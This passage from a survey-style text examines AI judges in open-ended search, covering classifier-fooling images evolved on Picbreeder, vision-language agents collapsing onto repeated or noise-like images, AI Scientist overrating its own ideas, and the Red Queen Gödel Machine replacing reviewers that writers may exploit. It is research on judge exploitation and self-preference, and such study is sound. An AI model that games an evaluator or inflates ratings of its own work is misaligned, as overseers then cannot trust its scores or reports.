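A judge kept outside the search can't help find anything. Most of the texts in *TerraLingua* had a novelty rating of zero, and the simulation went on producing them. Researchers who want more of the good texts have to act on the ratings. Comparing eight sets of conditions, as *TerraLingua* did, applies very little selection pressure. But if a program uses the ratings to adjust the conditions over thousands of runs, the judge is selecting again, and its mistakes matter as much as they do in ASAL.

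## Picbreeder: evolved images chosen by people and by models

The clearest case of a search exploiting an image model (a classifier) came ten years before ASAL. The search used the same kind of small, picture-drawing networks that people had already been breeding by eye on the website Picbreeder. In 2026, another team had vision-language models choose pictures on a copy of the site. Because people, a classifier and vision-language models have all chosen among the same kind of picture, their choices are unusually easy to compare.

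### Networks that draw

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that generates an image one pixel at a time. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*).

The neurons in a CPPN use functions that produce regular patterns. A Gaussian has the same value at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so it makes the left and right halves match, while a sine wave makes a pattern repeat. Here is a made-up example:

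brightness = sigmoid(4 · exp(−x²) + 2 · sin(10y) − 2)

This draws a bright vertical band crossed by horizontal stripes. The sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Changing the 10 to a 20 doubles the number of stripes across the whole picture. A mutation therefore tends to alter the entire design and can't easily change just one corner.

The NEAT algorithm evolves these networks. It starts with very small ones and gradually adds neurons and connections, so later pictures inherit the symmetries and repetitions of earlier ones.

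### Breeding by eye

Picbreeder users picked the pictures they liked from a grid, and the program bred the next grid from those. Users could publish a result or start from a picture someone else had published. Most earlier tools of this kind had one user at a time, who soon got tired. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues proposed combining many people's choices, in a domain where it is hard to write down what makes a picture good. After seven years the site had over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 published images, according to Stanley's slides for *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

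Users found some of the best images by accident. Lehman and colleagues describe how Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding from a picture of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. This gave him the idea for novelty search.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, could not evolve the site's skull or butterfly again when its explicit objective was to match them. Gradient descent can reproduce the skull exactly, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues found that the resulting network's internal representation is tangled. Changing a single weight in the network that people bred can open the skull's mouth or make an eye wink, while similar changes to the trained network ruin the picture.

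### A classifier as the breeder

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune presented two studies in 2015 that replaced Picbreeder's users with an image classifier. In the first, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), they used AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, and LeNet, which reads handwritten digits. Their search was a version of MAP-Elites with one cell per category. Each cell held the picture that had so far received the classifier's highest confidence for that category.

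They ran the search with CPPNs and also with a direct encoding, in which evolution could set every pixel separately.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The last figure is about the same as the score AlexNet gives real photographs, but most of the pictures were unrecognisable. The pixel images looked like television static, and the CPPN images looked like abstract patterns. Pixel evolution mostly failed against AlexNet, but it found images that scored at least 99% for 45 categories.

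CPPNs can draw recognisable things, so the encoding did not cause the unrecognisable pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder, its top label was often related to the breeder's title. The search found unrecognisable pictures because they scored as well as recognisable ones and were evidently easier to reach.

Part of the reason is how a classifier computes confidence. It gives each category a raw score z and converts the scores like this:

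confidence in category i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

If "starfish" has a raw score of 16 and every other category has 0, the confidence is 99.99%. The formula only compares the categories with one another, so it doesn't measure whether the picture looks like anything. To get high confidence, a picture needs only the features that separate starfish from the other 999 categories, and the evolved "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Repeating a feature often raised confidence too, and removing some of the copies usually lowered it a little.

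Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model would be harder to fool if it also estimated how probable an image is, because it could lower its confidence when the image is very improbable. That might work for a security camera, but in open-ended search it would also penalize images that are improbable because nobody has made anything like them before.

### Retraining on the fooling images

The obvious fix is to add the fooling images to the training data as a separate category. The researchers trained new networks this way and then evolved images to fool them.

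Retraining on fooling images didn't help the network that classified digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that scored 99.99% confidence. A single round cut median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7% for the network trained on photographs, though the researchers had to add 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary category. They suspect retraining worked better with photographs because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from them than from digits.

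When the researchers gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it classified 45 of them as fooling images. It had learned to recognise CPPN images in general, including good ones. If it had judged a picture-breeding search, it would have given low scores to most of these pictures, which people had liked enough to publish.

They also tried to fool three networks with different architectures at once, using the average of their confidence scores. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images scoring at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories, so each network gave those images at least 70%. The median was 65.2%. The three together were harder to fool than AlexNet alone, but still not reliable. Networks trained on the same photographs share some weaknesses. When images were evolved to fool another network, GoogLeNet, AlexNet's top label matched GoogLeNet's for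 20.7% of them, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

### The same method as an artist

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped the pictures would be recognisable, and some were, at least to viewers who knew the label. They entered a selection in a competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them.

The second 2015 study presented much the same method under the name "innovation engine". Evolution supplies the variety and a neural network selects which results to keep. An article based on an interview with Clune, Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations*, calls the two parts the artist and the judge. The study again used CPPNs, MAP-Elites, the 1,000 ImageNet categories and the classifier's confidence as the measure of quality. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) lists strawberries, televisions and doughnuts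 among the results, and notes that the same team had shown how easily such images fool a network.

Whether the search exploited the classifier depends on which human judgment the classifier stands for. If it stands for people asked "Is this a starfish?", the search did exploit it, because unrecognisable pictures with a handful of telltale features scored as high as real photographs. If it stands for people asked "Is this worth looking at?", the answer is less clear, because an orange and blue abstraction can be a good picture without resembling a starfish. The art competition is weak evidence on the second question, since the researchers chose what to submit and the jury never compared those pictures with CPPN images that had evolved without a classifier.

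A follow-up, *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* by Lehman, Risi and Clune, did ask people, but only about resemblance. It evolved solid objects and made fooling harder by rendering each object from six angles and multiplying the six confidence scores, so a shape that looked like a mushroom from only one side scored poorly. Then 23 people each answered 20 questions. Each question showed three objects and asked how well each resembled a category. One object had scored above 95% for that category, one had scored about 20%, and one had scored highly for a different category.

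People mostly agreed with the classifier, and the group as a whole never chose the unrelated object. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the questions covered only categories where evolution had done well. Lehman, Risi and Clune report a significant difference between the unrelated object and each of the others, but none between the 20% object and the 95% one, and most of a search takes place between those two scores. They also let the background colour evolve, which raised the scores, perhaps partly because a blue background can raise the classifier's fish score for a shape even when the shape itself hasn't improved.

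### Vision-language models take over the site

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and gave it to vision-language models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026). For comparison, they had the historical record of 9,758 images that people published between 2008 and about 2016.

In each session, the model looks at 100 images from the archive, in five groups of 20: the top-rated, the best recent ones, those most often used as starting points, the newest, and a random sample. It picks one to start from or begins with random networks. It then sees 15 images at a time and chooses one or more as parents, repeating this for 20 generations. Finally, it publishes one image with a title. After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5, and those ratings help determine which images the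 model sees in later sessions.

The researchers ran each setting six times. Across the 2,000 sessions in each run, the model viewed up to 600,000 pictures and made about 40,000 choices. No formula adds up its preferences, but any quirk that affects many of its choices can shape the archive.

The experiment differs from the human site in session length and goals. Earle and colleagues fixed the session length because the agents otherwise published almost at once. On the human site, half of all sessions had 11 generations or fewer, and the longest had 765. People on Picbreeder could evolve whatever they liked, but the agents' instructions give each one the goal of evolving "images that resemble familiar real-world objects", even though the researchers describe the agents as free of explicit objectives.

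### Measuring an archive

The researchers thought the human archive was plainly better and looked for numbers that would capture the difference. The first, semantic recall, measures how well an archive covers a list of 1,824 nouns for everyday things:

recall = average over nouns of [highest similarity between that noun and any image]

The similarities come from SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP. (The paper's text describes distances, but its results treat higher values as better, which only makes sense for similarities.)

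Visual coverage measures how spread out the images are. A program picks 100 images from the archive, each as far as possible from those already picked, and then finds the image that is farthest from all of them:

coverage = highest, over all images, of [distance to the nearest of the 100 picked images]

A coverage of 0.68 means the archive contains 101 images that are all at least 0.68 apart. The other 1,899 images could be identical without lowering the score.

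Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes one sentence about each image, and another model turns the sentences into embeddings. The last measure, tree balance, is low when most images in the family tree descend from a few favourites.

| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
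| Every choice random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default (one step of memory) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| All selections random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Ten steps of memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Full memory | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
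| 100 personas | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The coverage scores fall within a very narrow range. An archive built entirely from random choices has a semantic coverage of 0.692, and the human archive's is only 0.038 higher. By both measures of coverage, the default agents' archives were hardly more varied than random ones.

### Random choices and memory

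In one set of experiments, the program sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. Doing this a quarter of the time raised both kinds of coverage without hurting recall. Higher rates made the pictures less legible, and recall fell to 0.085 when half the actions were replaced and 0.084 when three quarters were. When all selections were random, the model still chose the starting points and rated the archive, and these choices alone were enough to produce a few recognisable forms.

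More memory did not always help. An agent without memory often published near-copies of the same picture. Letting it see one earlier step fixed much of this, but adding a second made the results worse (recall 0.083, semantic coverage 0.675), and with ten steps recall was slightly below the random baseline. With full memory, coverage recovered to about the default level, but that setting also included an instruction not to publish anything redundant or boring, so memory may have had little to do with the recovery.

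People also made bolder jumps between subjects. One human line of published images goes from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. A comparable line by the agents starts with an abstract bird and reaches a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

### Foxes and soda cans

The default archives contained dozens of slight variations on a few forms, especially foxes and fishbones. With ten steps of memory, several runs filled with nearly photorealistic soda cans seen from above. A replay of one such run on the team's project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), ends with a can lid in every place on the top-rated board, each with an average rating of 5.00. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms.

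This is collapse because the raters gave the fiftieth soda can the same mark as the first, even though they were looking at a sample of the archive. A single soda can drawn by a tiny network may well deserve a high mark.

People who build on one another's pictures also converge on similar subjects. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied 130,882 images from Artbreeder, a site where users remix pictures with generative models. During a contest, the images drifted towards favourite subjects such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. The generative models may have caused some of this drift, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human choices. Still, convergence alone doesn't show that a model judge's taste differs from ours.

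### A thousand personas

To imitate a crowd, Earle and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 personality traits and put one at the top of the agent's instructions in each session. The published sample includes "You are searching for a visual representation of 'jealousy'" and a preference for images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke.

Ten personas didn't help. Each one ran about 200 sessions and kept finding and extending its own earlier work in the archive. One persona searching for the red of terracotta clay published many almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personas, each ran only about two sessions and usually had to start from another persona's picture. Semantic coverage rose to 0.734, slightly above the 0.730 for people.

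But 10 to 20% of the images in these archives were busy, mostly grey patterns in which the researchers could not recognize anything. The other settings had almost no such patterns. Earle and colleagues call them "something like adversarial attacks" and cite the fooling images of 2014, and the project page makes the same comparison. The researchers did not test why the patterns spread.

The agents' assigned traits can explain at least some of the noisy images. One trait reads "You are drawn to the aesthetic of bad analog TV reception", and an agent with that trait is following its instructions when it publishes static. Of the 40 traits in the published sample, three clearly describe a taste for this kind of image. If that share holds for all 1,000, such agents would publish about 150 of a run's 2,000 images, compared with the 200 to 400 noisy images the researchers describe. So these traits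 could explain much of the noise, and the sample is too small to rule out that they explain all of it.

The more worrying explanation is that agents identified things in the patterns that weren't there. Many persona traits involve something with no definite appearance, such as guilt or the smell of cinnamon. Earle and colleagues suggest that a model playing such a role may too readily find its theme in a meaningless image. Strange instructions are not the only cause, however, because weaker models drifted towards noise even without personas. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite filled its archives with psychedelic patterns, and two Qwen models produced little else.

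### Was the metric fooled too?

The lead over people is less than a third of the 0.734 score's standard error of 0.013. Matching people would still be remarkable if the score measured what it appears to measure.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the images and wrote the captions used to calculate the score, much as similar models both selected and counted the tasks in OMNI-EPIC. If the model interprets a grey pattern as jealousy when selecting it, its caption may well be equally specific. The score is also unusually sensitive to noisy images, because a high score requires only 101 well-separated captions. A run with 200 to 400 noisy images has more than enough to supply them all.

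Captions could inflate the score even if no agent was fooled. A model asked to describe a pattern that resembles nothing has to guess, and it might call one pattern a fingerprint and a nearly identical one an alien landscape. The embeddings of those captions would be far apart, so the archive would seem more varied than it is.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. Visual coverage, which was measured without Gemini, also rose with the number of personas, although people still scored higher, at 0.681 against 0.665, with a standard error of 0.004. Random archives also contain plenty of noise but have low semantic coverage, so noise doesn't automatically earn a high score. But we would also expect random archives to score low if selection had favoured the kind of noise that Gemini labels as meaningful.

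The other measures can't resolve the question. Recall uses only the best image for each noun, so hundreds of meaningless images don't lower an archive's score. The researchers also averaged each image's similarity to its closest noun, which noise should lower. That average fell as they added personas. They attributed the drop to less repetition, because an archive can score well by publishing one sharp image over and over, but more noise would also lower the average.

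The easiest check would be to remove the noisy images and recalculate semantic coverage. If it dropped from about 0.73 to about 0.71, the level with 100 personas, the difference would have come from noise and not from real variety.

### Captioning the same image many times

Earle and colleagues propose a different test, which is to caption each noisy image repeatedly and measure how much the captions vary. With m captions of one image, a natural measure is:

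spread = average distance between the embeddings of any two of the m captions

A low spread would mean that the model interprets the pattern consistently, perhaps in a way that suited a particular persona. A high spread would fit the researchers' guess that the patterns act as hubs, which many agents in turn have nudged until they satisfy several preferences at once and can pass for many things. It would also fit guesswork by the captioner. Comparing the evolved patterns with noise from the random archives could separate these explanations. If both had the same spread, there would be nothing special about the evolved patterns.

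Either way, the test would tell us about Gemini and not about people.

### A study with human raters

Earle and colleagues also call for user studies. To find out whether the noise is an exploit, a study would need to mix images from the 1,000-persona, default, fully random and human archives so that raters don't know the source. It could take 50 images from early sessions and 50 from late sessions of each of the 18 model and random archives, plus 200 from the human archive, for a total of 2,000 images. With five people rating each image, that would be 10,000 ratings. By comparison, the team had spent about $150,000 on Gemini.

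Raters would first look through a sample of the archive, as the agents did, because they can't tell that a fiftieth soda can is repetitive unless they have seen the others. They would then rate how much each new image adds and write down what it shows. They should also say which images they would breed from. On Artbreeder, images that were more novel got more likes but slightly fewer remixes, so asking only what people like could be misleading about what they would build on.

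People's descriptions of the images could replace Gemini's captions when calculating semantic coverage, and their ratings would show whether late images are any better than early ones. If noise became more common during a run and Gemini kept rating it highly while people rated it no better than random images, the noise would meet the test for an exploit.

That would not settle whether the agents told to like static were fooled. To test this, the study could give some human raters the same traits and ask them to choose from the same grids of 15. If raters told to like bad television reception also pick the static, the agent followed its instructions. The agents were fooled if raters told to look for campfire smoke or jealousy pass over the patterns the agents chose.

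## Research papers: replacing the judge while the search runs

On the rebuilt Picbreeder, the same model judged every session. The most developed attempt to replace the judge during a search dates from 2026 and involves programs that write and review scientific papers. Models in this field have graded their own work since at least 2024.

### The AI Scientist grades its own ideas

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns a machine-learning idea into a finished paper for under $15. It starts from a small working experiment, gives a language model an archive of earlier ideas, and prompts it for a new research direction. The model scores each of its ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, then searches a publication database and discards ideas too close to existing work. The system then runs the experiments and writes the paper, and a reviewer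 built on GPT-4o accepts or rejects it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed splitting a diffusion model (a type of generative model) into two branches, one for overall structure and one for detail. It rated the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 each for novelty and feasibility, but the automated reviewer gave the finished paper 5 and rejected it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Claude overrated its ideas. Claude was also lenient when checking novelty, passing 49 of its own 51 ideas on this topic. The automated reviewer gave the resulting papers an average of 3.8, while human reviewers give papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference, an average of about 6.

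This kind of overrating is an error but not an exploit. The design lets reviews of finished papers guide later ideas, but in the experiments the system generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, so it never selected for what the reviewer liked.

The system has since improved. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that *Nature* published an account of it in March 2026 and that one of the system's manuscripts had passed peer review at a 2025 conference workshop. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it was not very selective.

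### Promising ideas, disappointing studies

Finding out whether a research idea is good requires doing the research, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to do it for *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study by the same team, experts had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. The comparison was uneven, because the model's system produced 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked them in an automatic tournament (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026), while each person contributed one idea (*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, 2026). *Deep Research* (2025) adds that model judges in the earlier study agreed with the expert reviewers less well than people did.

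For the follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 24 of the machine ideas and 19 of the human ones to researchers, who spent 103 hours on average carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average rating (1 to 10) | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
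|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Ratings of machine ideas fell significantly more than ratings of human ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but with so few ideas those final differences could be due to chance. Excitement is the rating closest to interestingness, and for machine ideas the correlation between excitement ratings before and after the work was −0.32. With 24 ideas, that could also be chance, but there is no sign that the early ratings predicted the later ones.

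Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and they also gave credit for plans that nobody could afford. One reviewer was excited by a machine-generated idea because it included a study with native speakers of many languages, but the researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead. Researchers made the same substitution for planned human evaluations in six machine-generated ideas and no human ones, though leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

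Human ratings are therefore a reliable reference only if people rate the right thing. Experts who read the proposals were as impressed as a model might have been. The automatic tournament may have added to the problem by selecting proposals that sounded good, but nobody implemented a random sample of the unranked ideas to check. The ideas also came from a 2024 model and covered only prompting methods for language models.

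Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, found a similar gap in code. In ten machine-learning contests, agents' solutions performed worse than those of human medal winners, but GPT-5 rated them more novel relative to the hundreds or thousands of public solutions to each contest. GPT-5's ratings agreed well with people's (a correlation of 0.73) when it compared an attempt with the same agent's earlier attempts, but that figure doesn't cover the comparison with human solutions.

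### Model judges and working scientists

Agreement was much weaker when the judge needed to know a scientific field. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that models had generated from the question behind each scientist's own recent paper. The scientists rated them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Three models then rated hypotheses using the same instructions, and none of their correlations with the scientists exceeded 0.35. Existing judges and formulas did about as well as chance at picking the more novel of two hypotheses.

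A small model did better after Bao and colleagues trained it on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it picked the hypothesis the scientist considered more novel in 69% of pairs, while the best general-purpose reward model did so in 49%. For comparison, conference reviewers agree on which of two submissions is better about 61% of the time.

A judge trained on human labels also learns the labelers' habits. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and a hypothesis's probability of being true influenced them more than twice as much as its novelty did. A judge trained on their willingness to adopt ideas would steer a search towards safe, familiar ones. Bao and colleagues partly avoided this by training their judge on the separate ratings.

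### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes judges

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses human decisions to choose between judges. Its name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, under which species must keep adapting because their competitors do, and the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help.

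Each item in the archive is a folder of code and instructions. It contains a writer, a reviewer and a "meta-agent", which edits the folder. The search changes only the folders. The underlying language model, GPT-5.5 in the main paper-writing experiment, stays the same. The process runs in epochs:

1. The program freezes one reviewer for the epoch. A writer succeeds when this reviewer accepts its paper.
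2. The search either tests an existing folder or has a meta-agent edit a copy of one, favouring folders whose descendants have done well.
3. Meanwhile, the program tests the reviewers in other folders on an "anchor", a set of 100 papers by people, half of which human reviewers had accepted.
4. At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
5. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the papers and has the new reviewer judge them when the search returns to their writers.
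6. Machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted form a pool, and challengers in the next epoch earn credit for rejecting them.

The program compares cautious estimates of accuracy so that a challenger can't win through a few lucky answers. The estimate after S correct and F wrong answers is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. A challenger with 9 right out of 10 gets about 0.64, while a reviewer with 85 out of 100 gets about 0.78.

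### One replacement, worked through

Once there is a pool, a reviewer's score is:

score = a/2 + b/4 + c/4

Here a is the share of human-accepted papers that it accepts, b is the share of human-rejected papers that it rejects, and c is the share of the pool that it rejects. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0.5, and so does one that rejects everything. The figures in this example are invented and leave out the cautious estimate:

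| Reviewer | a | b | c | Accuracy on human papers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 80% | 30% | 85% | 0.725 |
| Challenger | 76% | 88% | 90% | 82% | 0.825 |

The challenger takes over even though it is less accurate on human papers, because it rejects far more of the pool.

Suppose the old reviewer had accepted 15 of writer A's 20 papers and 10 of writer B's 20. The new reviewer accepts 5 of A's and 8 of B's. If the program added the new verdicts to the old ones, A would lead by 20 to 18. Erasing the old verdicts puts B ahead by 8 to 5, and the search starts to build on B. The 25 papers that the old reviewer accepted become the next pool.

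Iacob and colleagues prove that replacing the judge can't lower the score used for selection if the program measures that score exactly. If every estimate is within η of the true value, the score can fall by at most 2η. This guarantee covers the fixed test items, not the papers that writers will produce next.

### What the writers gained

To compare writers, the researchers had each one produce 100 papers and gave them to four model reviewers. One reviewer came from the AI Scientist project, one from an earlier self-improving system, one from the baseline search and one from the new method. The table shows the share of papers that each accepted:

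| Writer | Search cost (million tokens) | AI Scientist reviewer | Earlier system's reviewer | Baseline reviewer | New reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.5 | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% |
| New method, similar cost | 44.6 | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% |
| New method, longer search | 221.8 | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% |

Acceptance rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the higher figure took about five times as much search. Most of the gain was already present with a similar amount of search. The gain also doesn't depend on the new method's own reviewer. Excluding that reviewer, average acceptance was 25.7% for the baseline, 42.0% for the new method with a similar amount of search, and 43.7% with the full search.

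All four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, as the writers did, so a weakness in that model could raise the scores in every column. The reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so the average depends heavily on who is on the panel. No person reviewed any of the papers.

Acceptance isn't the same as interestingness, because a careful but dull study can pass review and an exciting idea with thin evidence can fail. The writers also worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, so they did not choose their subjects. The initial writer was a single call to a language model, with no step for running experiments. Many of the edits behind the best writer concerned presentation, which helps a reader but doesn't make the research more interesting. These edits included setting a longer word target, removing stray formatting and continuing a text exactly where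 it had broken off.

The baseline may also have been easy to beat. Its frozen judge seems to have been the AI Scientist reviewer, which accepted 1% of its papers in the final test. A search has little to select on when its judge rejects nearly everything, so part of the gain may come from using a more informative judge rather than from replacing the judge repeatedly.

An experiment on olympiad proofs offers weak evidence that proof writers adapt to their own judge. The grader that had evolved alongside the best proof writer gave full marks to 12 of its 20 proofs, while two other graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. For proofs from a human-designed system, all three graders gave full marks to 11 of 20. The evolved grader was the most accurate of the three on human-marked proofs, so it may have been right to give full marks where the others did not, but the proof writer may also have learned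 to satisfy it. Human marking of the disputed proofs would settle the question.

### Was the old reviewer biased?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model. The baseline reviewer accepted 45% of the human papers in a test set and 64% to 86% of the machine papers, depending on which system wrote them.

The ratio may overstate the bias, because some of the machine papers may have deserved their higher rate. It also doesn't show whether the judge prefers GPT-5.5's writing in particular or fluent prose in general. Papers by a different model, with human ratings for all of them, would help distinguish these explanations.

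Using the pool, the search found a stricter reviewer, which accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% and 31% of the new writers' papers. With 100 papers in each group, each figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the human papers and the new writers' papers are equally good, which nobody measured.

The stricter reviewer was also less accurate on human papers, at 80%, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer from the same search and 88% for the baseline reviewer. People had accepted half of the 100 test papers, so we can calculate the verdicts from the published rates. The earlier reviewer accepted 38 of the 50 papers that people had accepted and 4 of the 50 that they had rejected. The stricter one accepted 31 and 1, which is three fewer mistakes on the rejected papers but seven more on the accepted ones.

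Nobody checked whether the lost papers were unusual, but the new instructions make that plausible. A paper must have a clear contribution, sound methods, adequate comparison with earlier work and well-supported claims, so one with a remarkable idea and a gap elsewhere would fail. The pool adds to the risk of rejecting unusual work because every paper in it counts as a correct rejection, however good the paper is. Retraining on fooling images carried the same risk, as the rejected Picbreeder pictures showed.

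### Which parts of the method matter

Iacob and colleagues also ran the paper search with parts switched off, using a cheaper model:

| Version | Reviewer's accuracy on the anchor |
|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% ± 10.3 |
| No pool | 91.2% ± 7.4 |
| No erasure | 92.9% ± 10.8 |
| Reviewer never replaced | 78.2% ± 4.4 |

Replacing the reviewer appears to produce a more accurate one. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether the pool or the erasure improves accuracy, though the pool is mainly meant to change how the reviewer treats machine-written papers.

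When the reviewer stayed fixed, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. The writer could have achieved this by exploiting the reviewer or by writing well, and no outside judge scored those papers.

Tests can show which programs work, so code allows a better check on whether a reviewer chosen for its anchor score also judges the search's new products well. In the coding experiment, six successive replacement reviewers each accepted more than 80% of the faulty changes to a program, despite having higher anchor scores than the original reviewer. Only the last replacement was much stricter. On 337 changes that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the faulty ones, compared with the earlier reviewer's 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of the working ones, compared with 89% for the earlier reviewer.

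The coding agent from this search solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks, and the baseline's agent solved 21. The search had produced its agent before the strict reviewer took over, so the stricter verdicts can't have contributed to it. Real tests also guided the search throughout.

### New judges, new mistakes

The judge is fixed within an epoch, so the writers can exploit it until the next checkpoint. The first checkpoint comes after 1,024 evaluations, and each later one comes when the total has doubled. With this schedule, judging old papers again takes at most twice the search budget, but the writers have longer to exploit each later judge. The epoch that ends at 8,192 evaluations contains as many evaluations as all the earlier epochs together.

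A later reviewer could also regain an old weakness. At each replacement, the program rebuilds the pool from the papers that the latest displaced reviewer accepted, without keeping the earlier pools. Unless the human papers happen to expose the weakness, nothing penalises a reviewer for it. An easy safeguard would be to keep a sample from every past pool.

The human labels are also limited because they record people's past decisions about papers, whereas Zhang and colleagues proposed for OMNI that people judge whatever the search was currently producing. Conferences have already made these decisions, so they take little effort to collect, but no such record exists for new Lenia patterns or invented theorems. The decisions are also noisy. In Lu and colleagues' sample of 500 conference submissions, the scores from two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.14.

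### Panels of judges

Instead of replacing one judge with another, a search can average several. If each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the average of k judges has an error variance of:

r + (1 − r)/k

If the judges' errors are independent, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.2 times that of a single judge. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.8, averaging five reduces it only to 0.84, and no panel, however large, gets it below 0.8. A panel therefore helps more when its members make different mistakes.

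Lu and colleagues found that combining five GPT-4o reviews made the verdicts steadier but hardly more accurate. Mixing models should help more, but the wrong answers in Zhou's study often fooled three model families at once, and Gangloff's two judges ranked theorems almost identically. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company have more similar ideas than models from different companies. This result is about ideas, not verdicts, but it suggests that choosing judges from several companies doesn't guarantee independence. Bao and colleagues argue that when one model approves of another's ideas, the agreement "reflects shared priors more than shared standards".

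A panel whose members never change also gives the search a fixed target. Replacing members can remove a weakness they share if human labels expose it and some challenger lacks it. In the paper-writing experiment, every challenger ran on GPT-5.5, so new instructions could correct a habit of judgment but probably not a gap in what the model can recognise. Challengers built on different models would offer a wider choice of replacements.

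People could supply the missing labels at a few checkpoints. If three experts reviewed each of 30 recently accepted machine papers at each of the last four checkpoints, the 360 reviews would cost $18,000 at the $50 per review that Si and colleagues paid. The reviews would show whether experts still agreed with the current judge's acceptances. Good machine papers could also be added to the anchor as acceptances, so that the next judge would not score higher for rejecting them.
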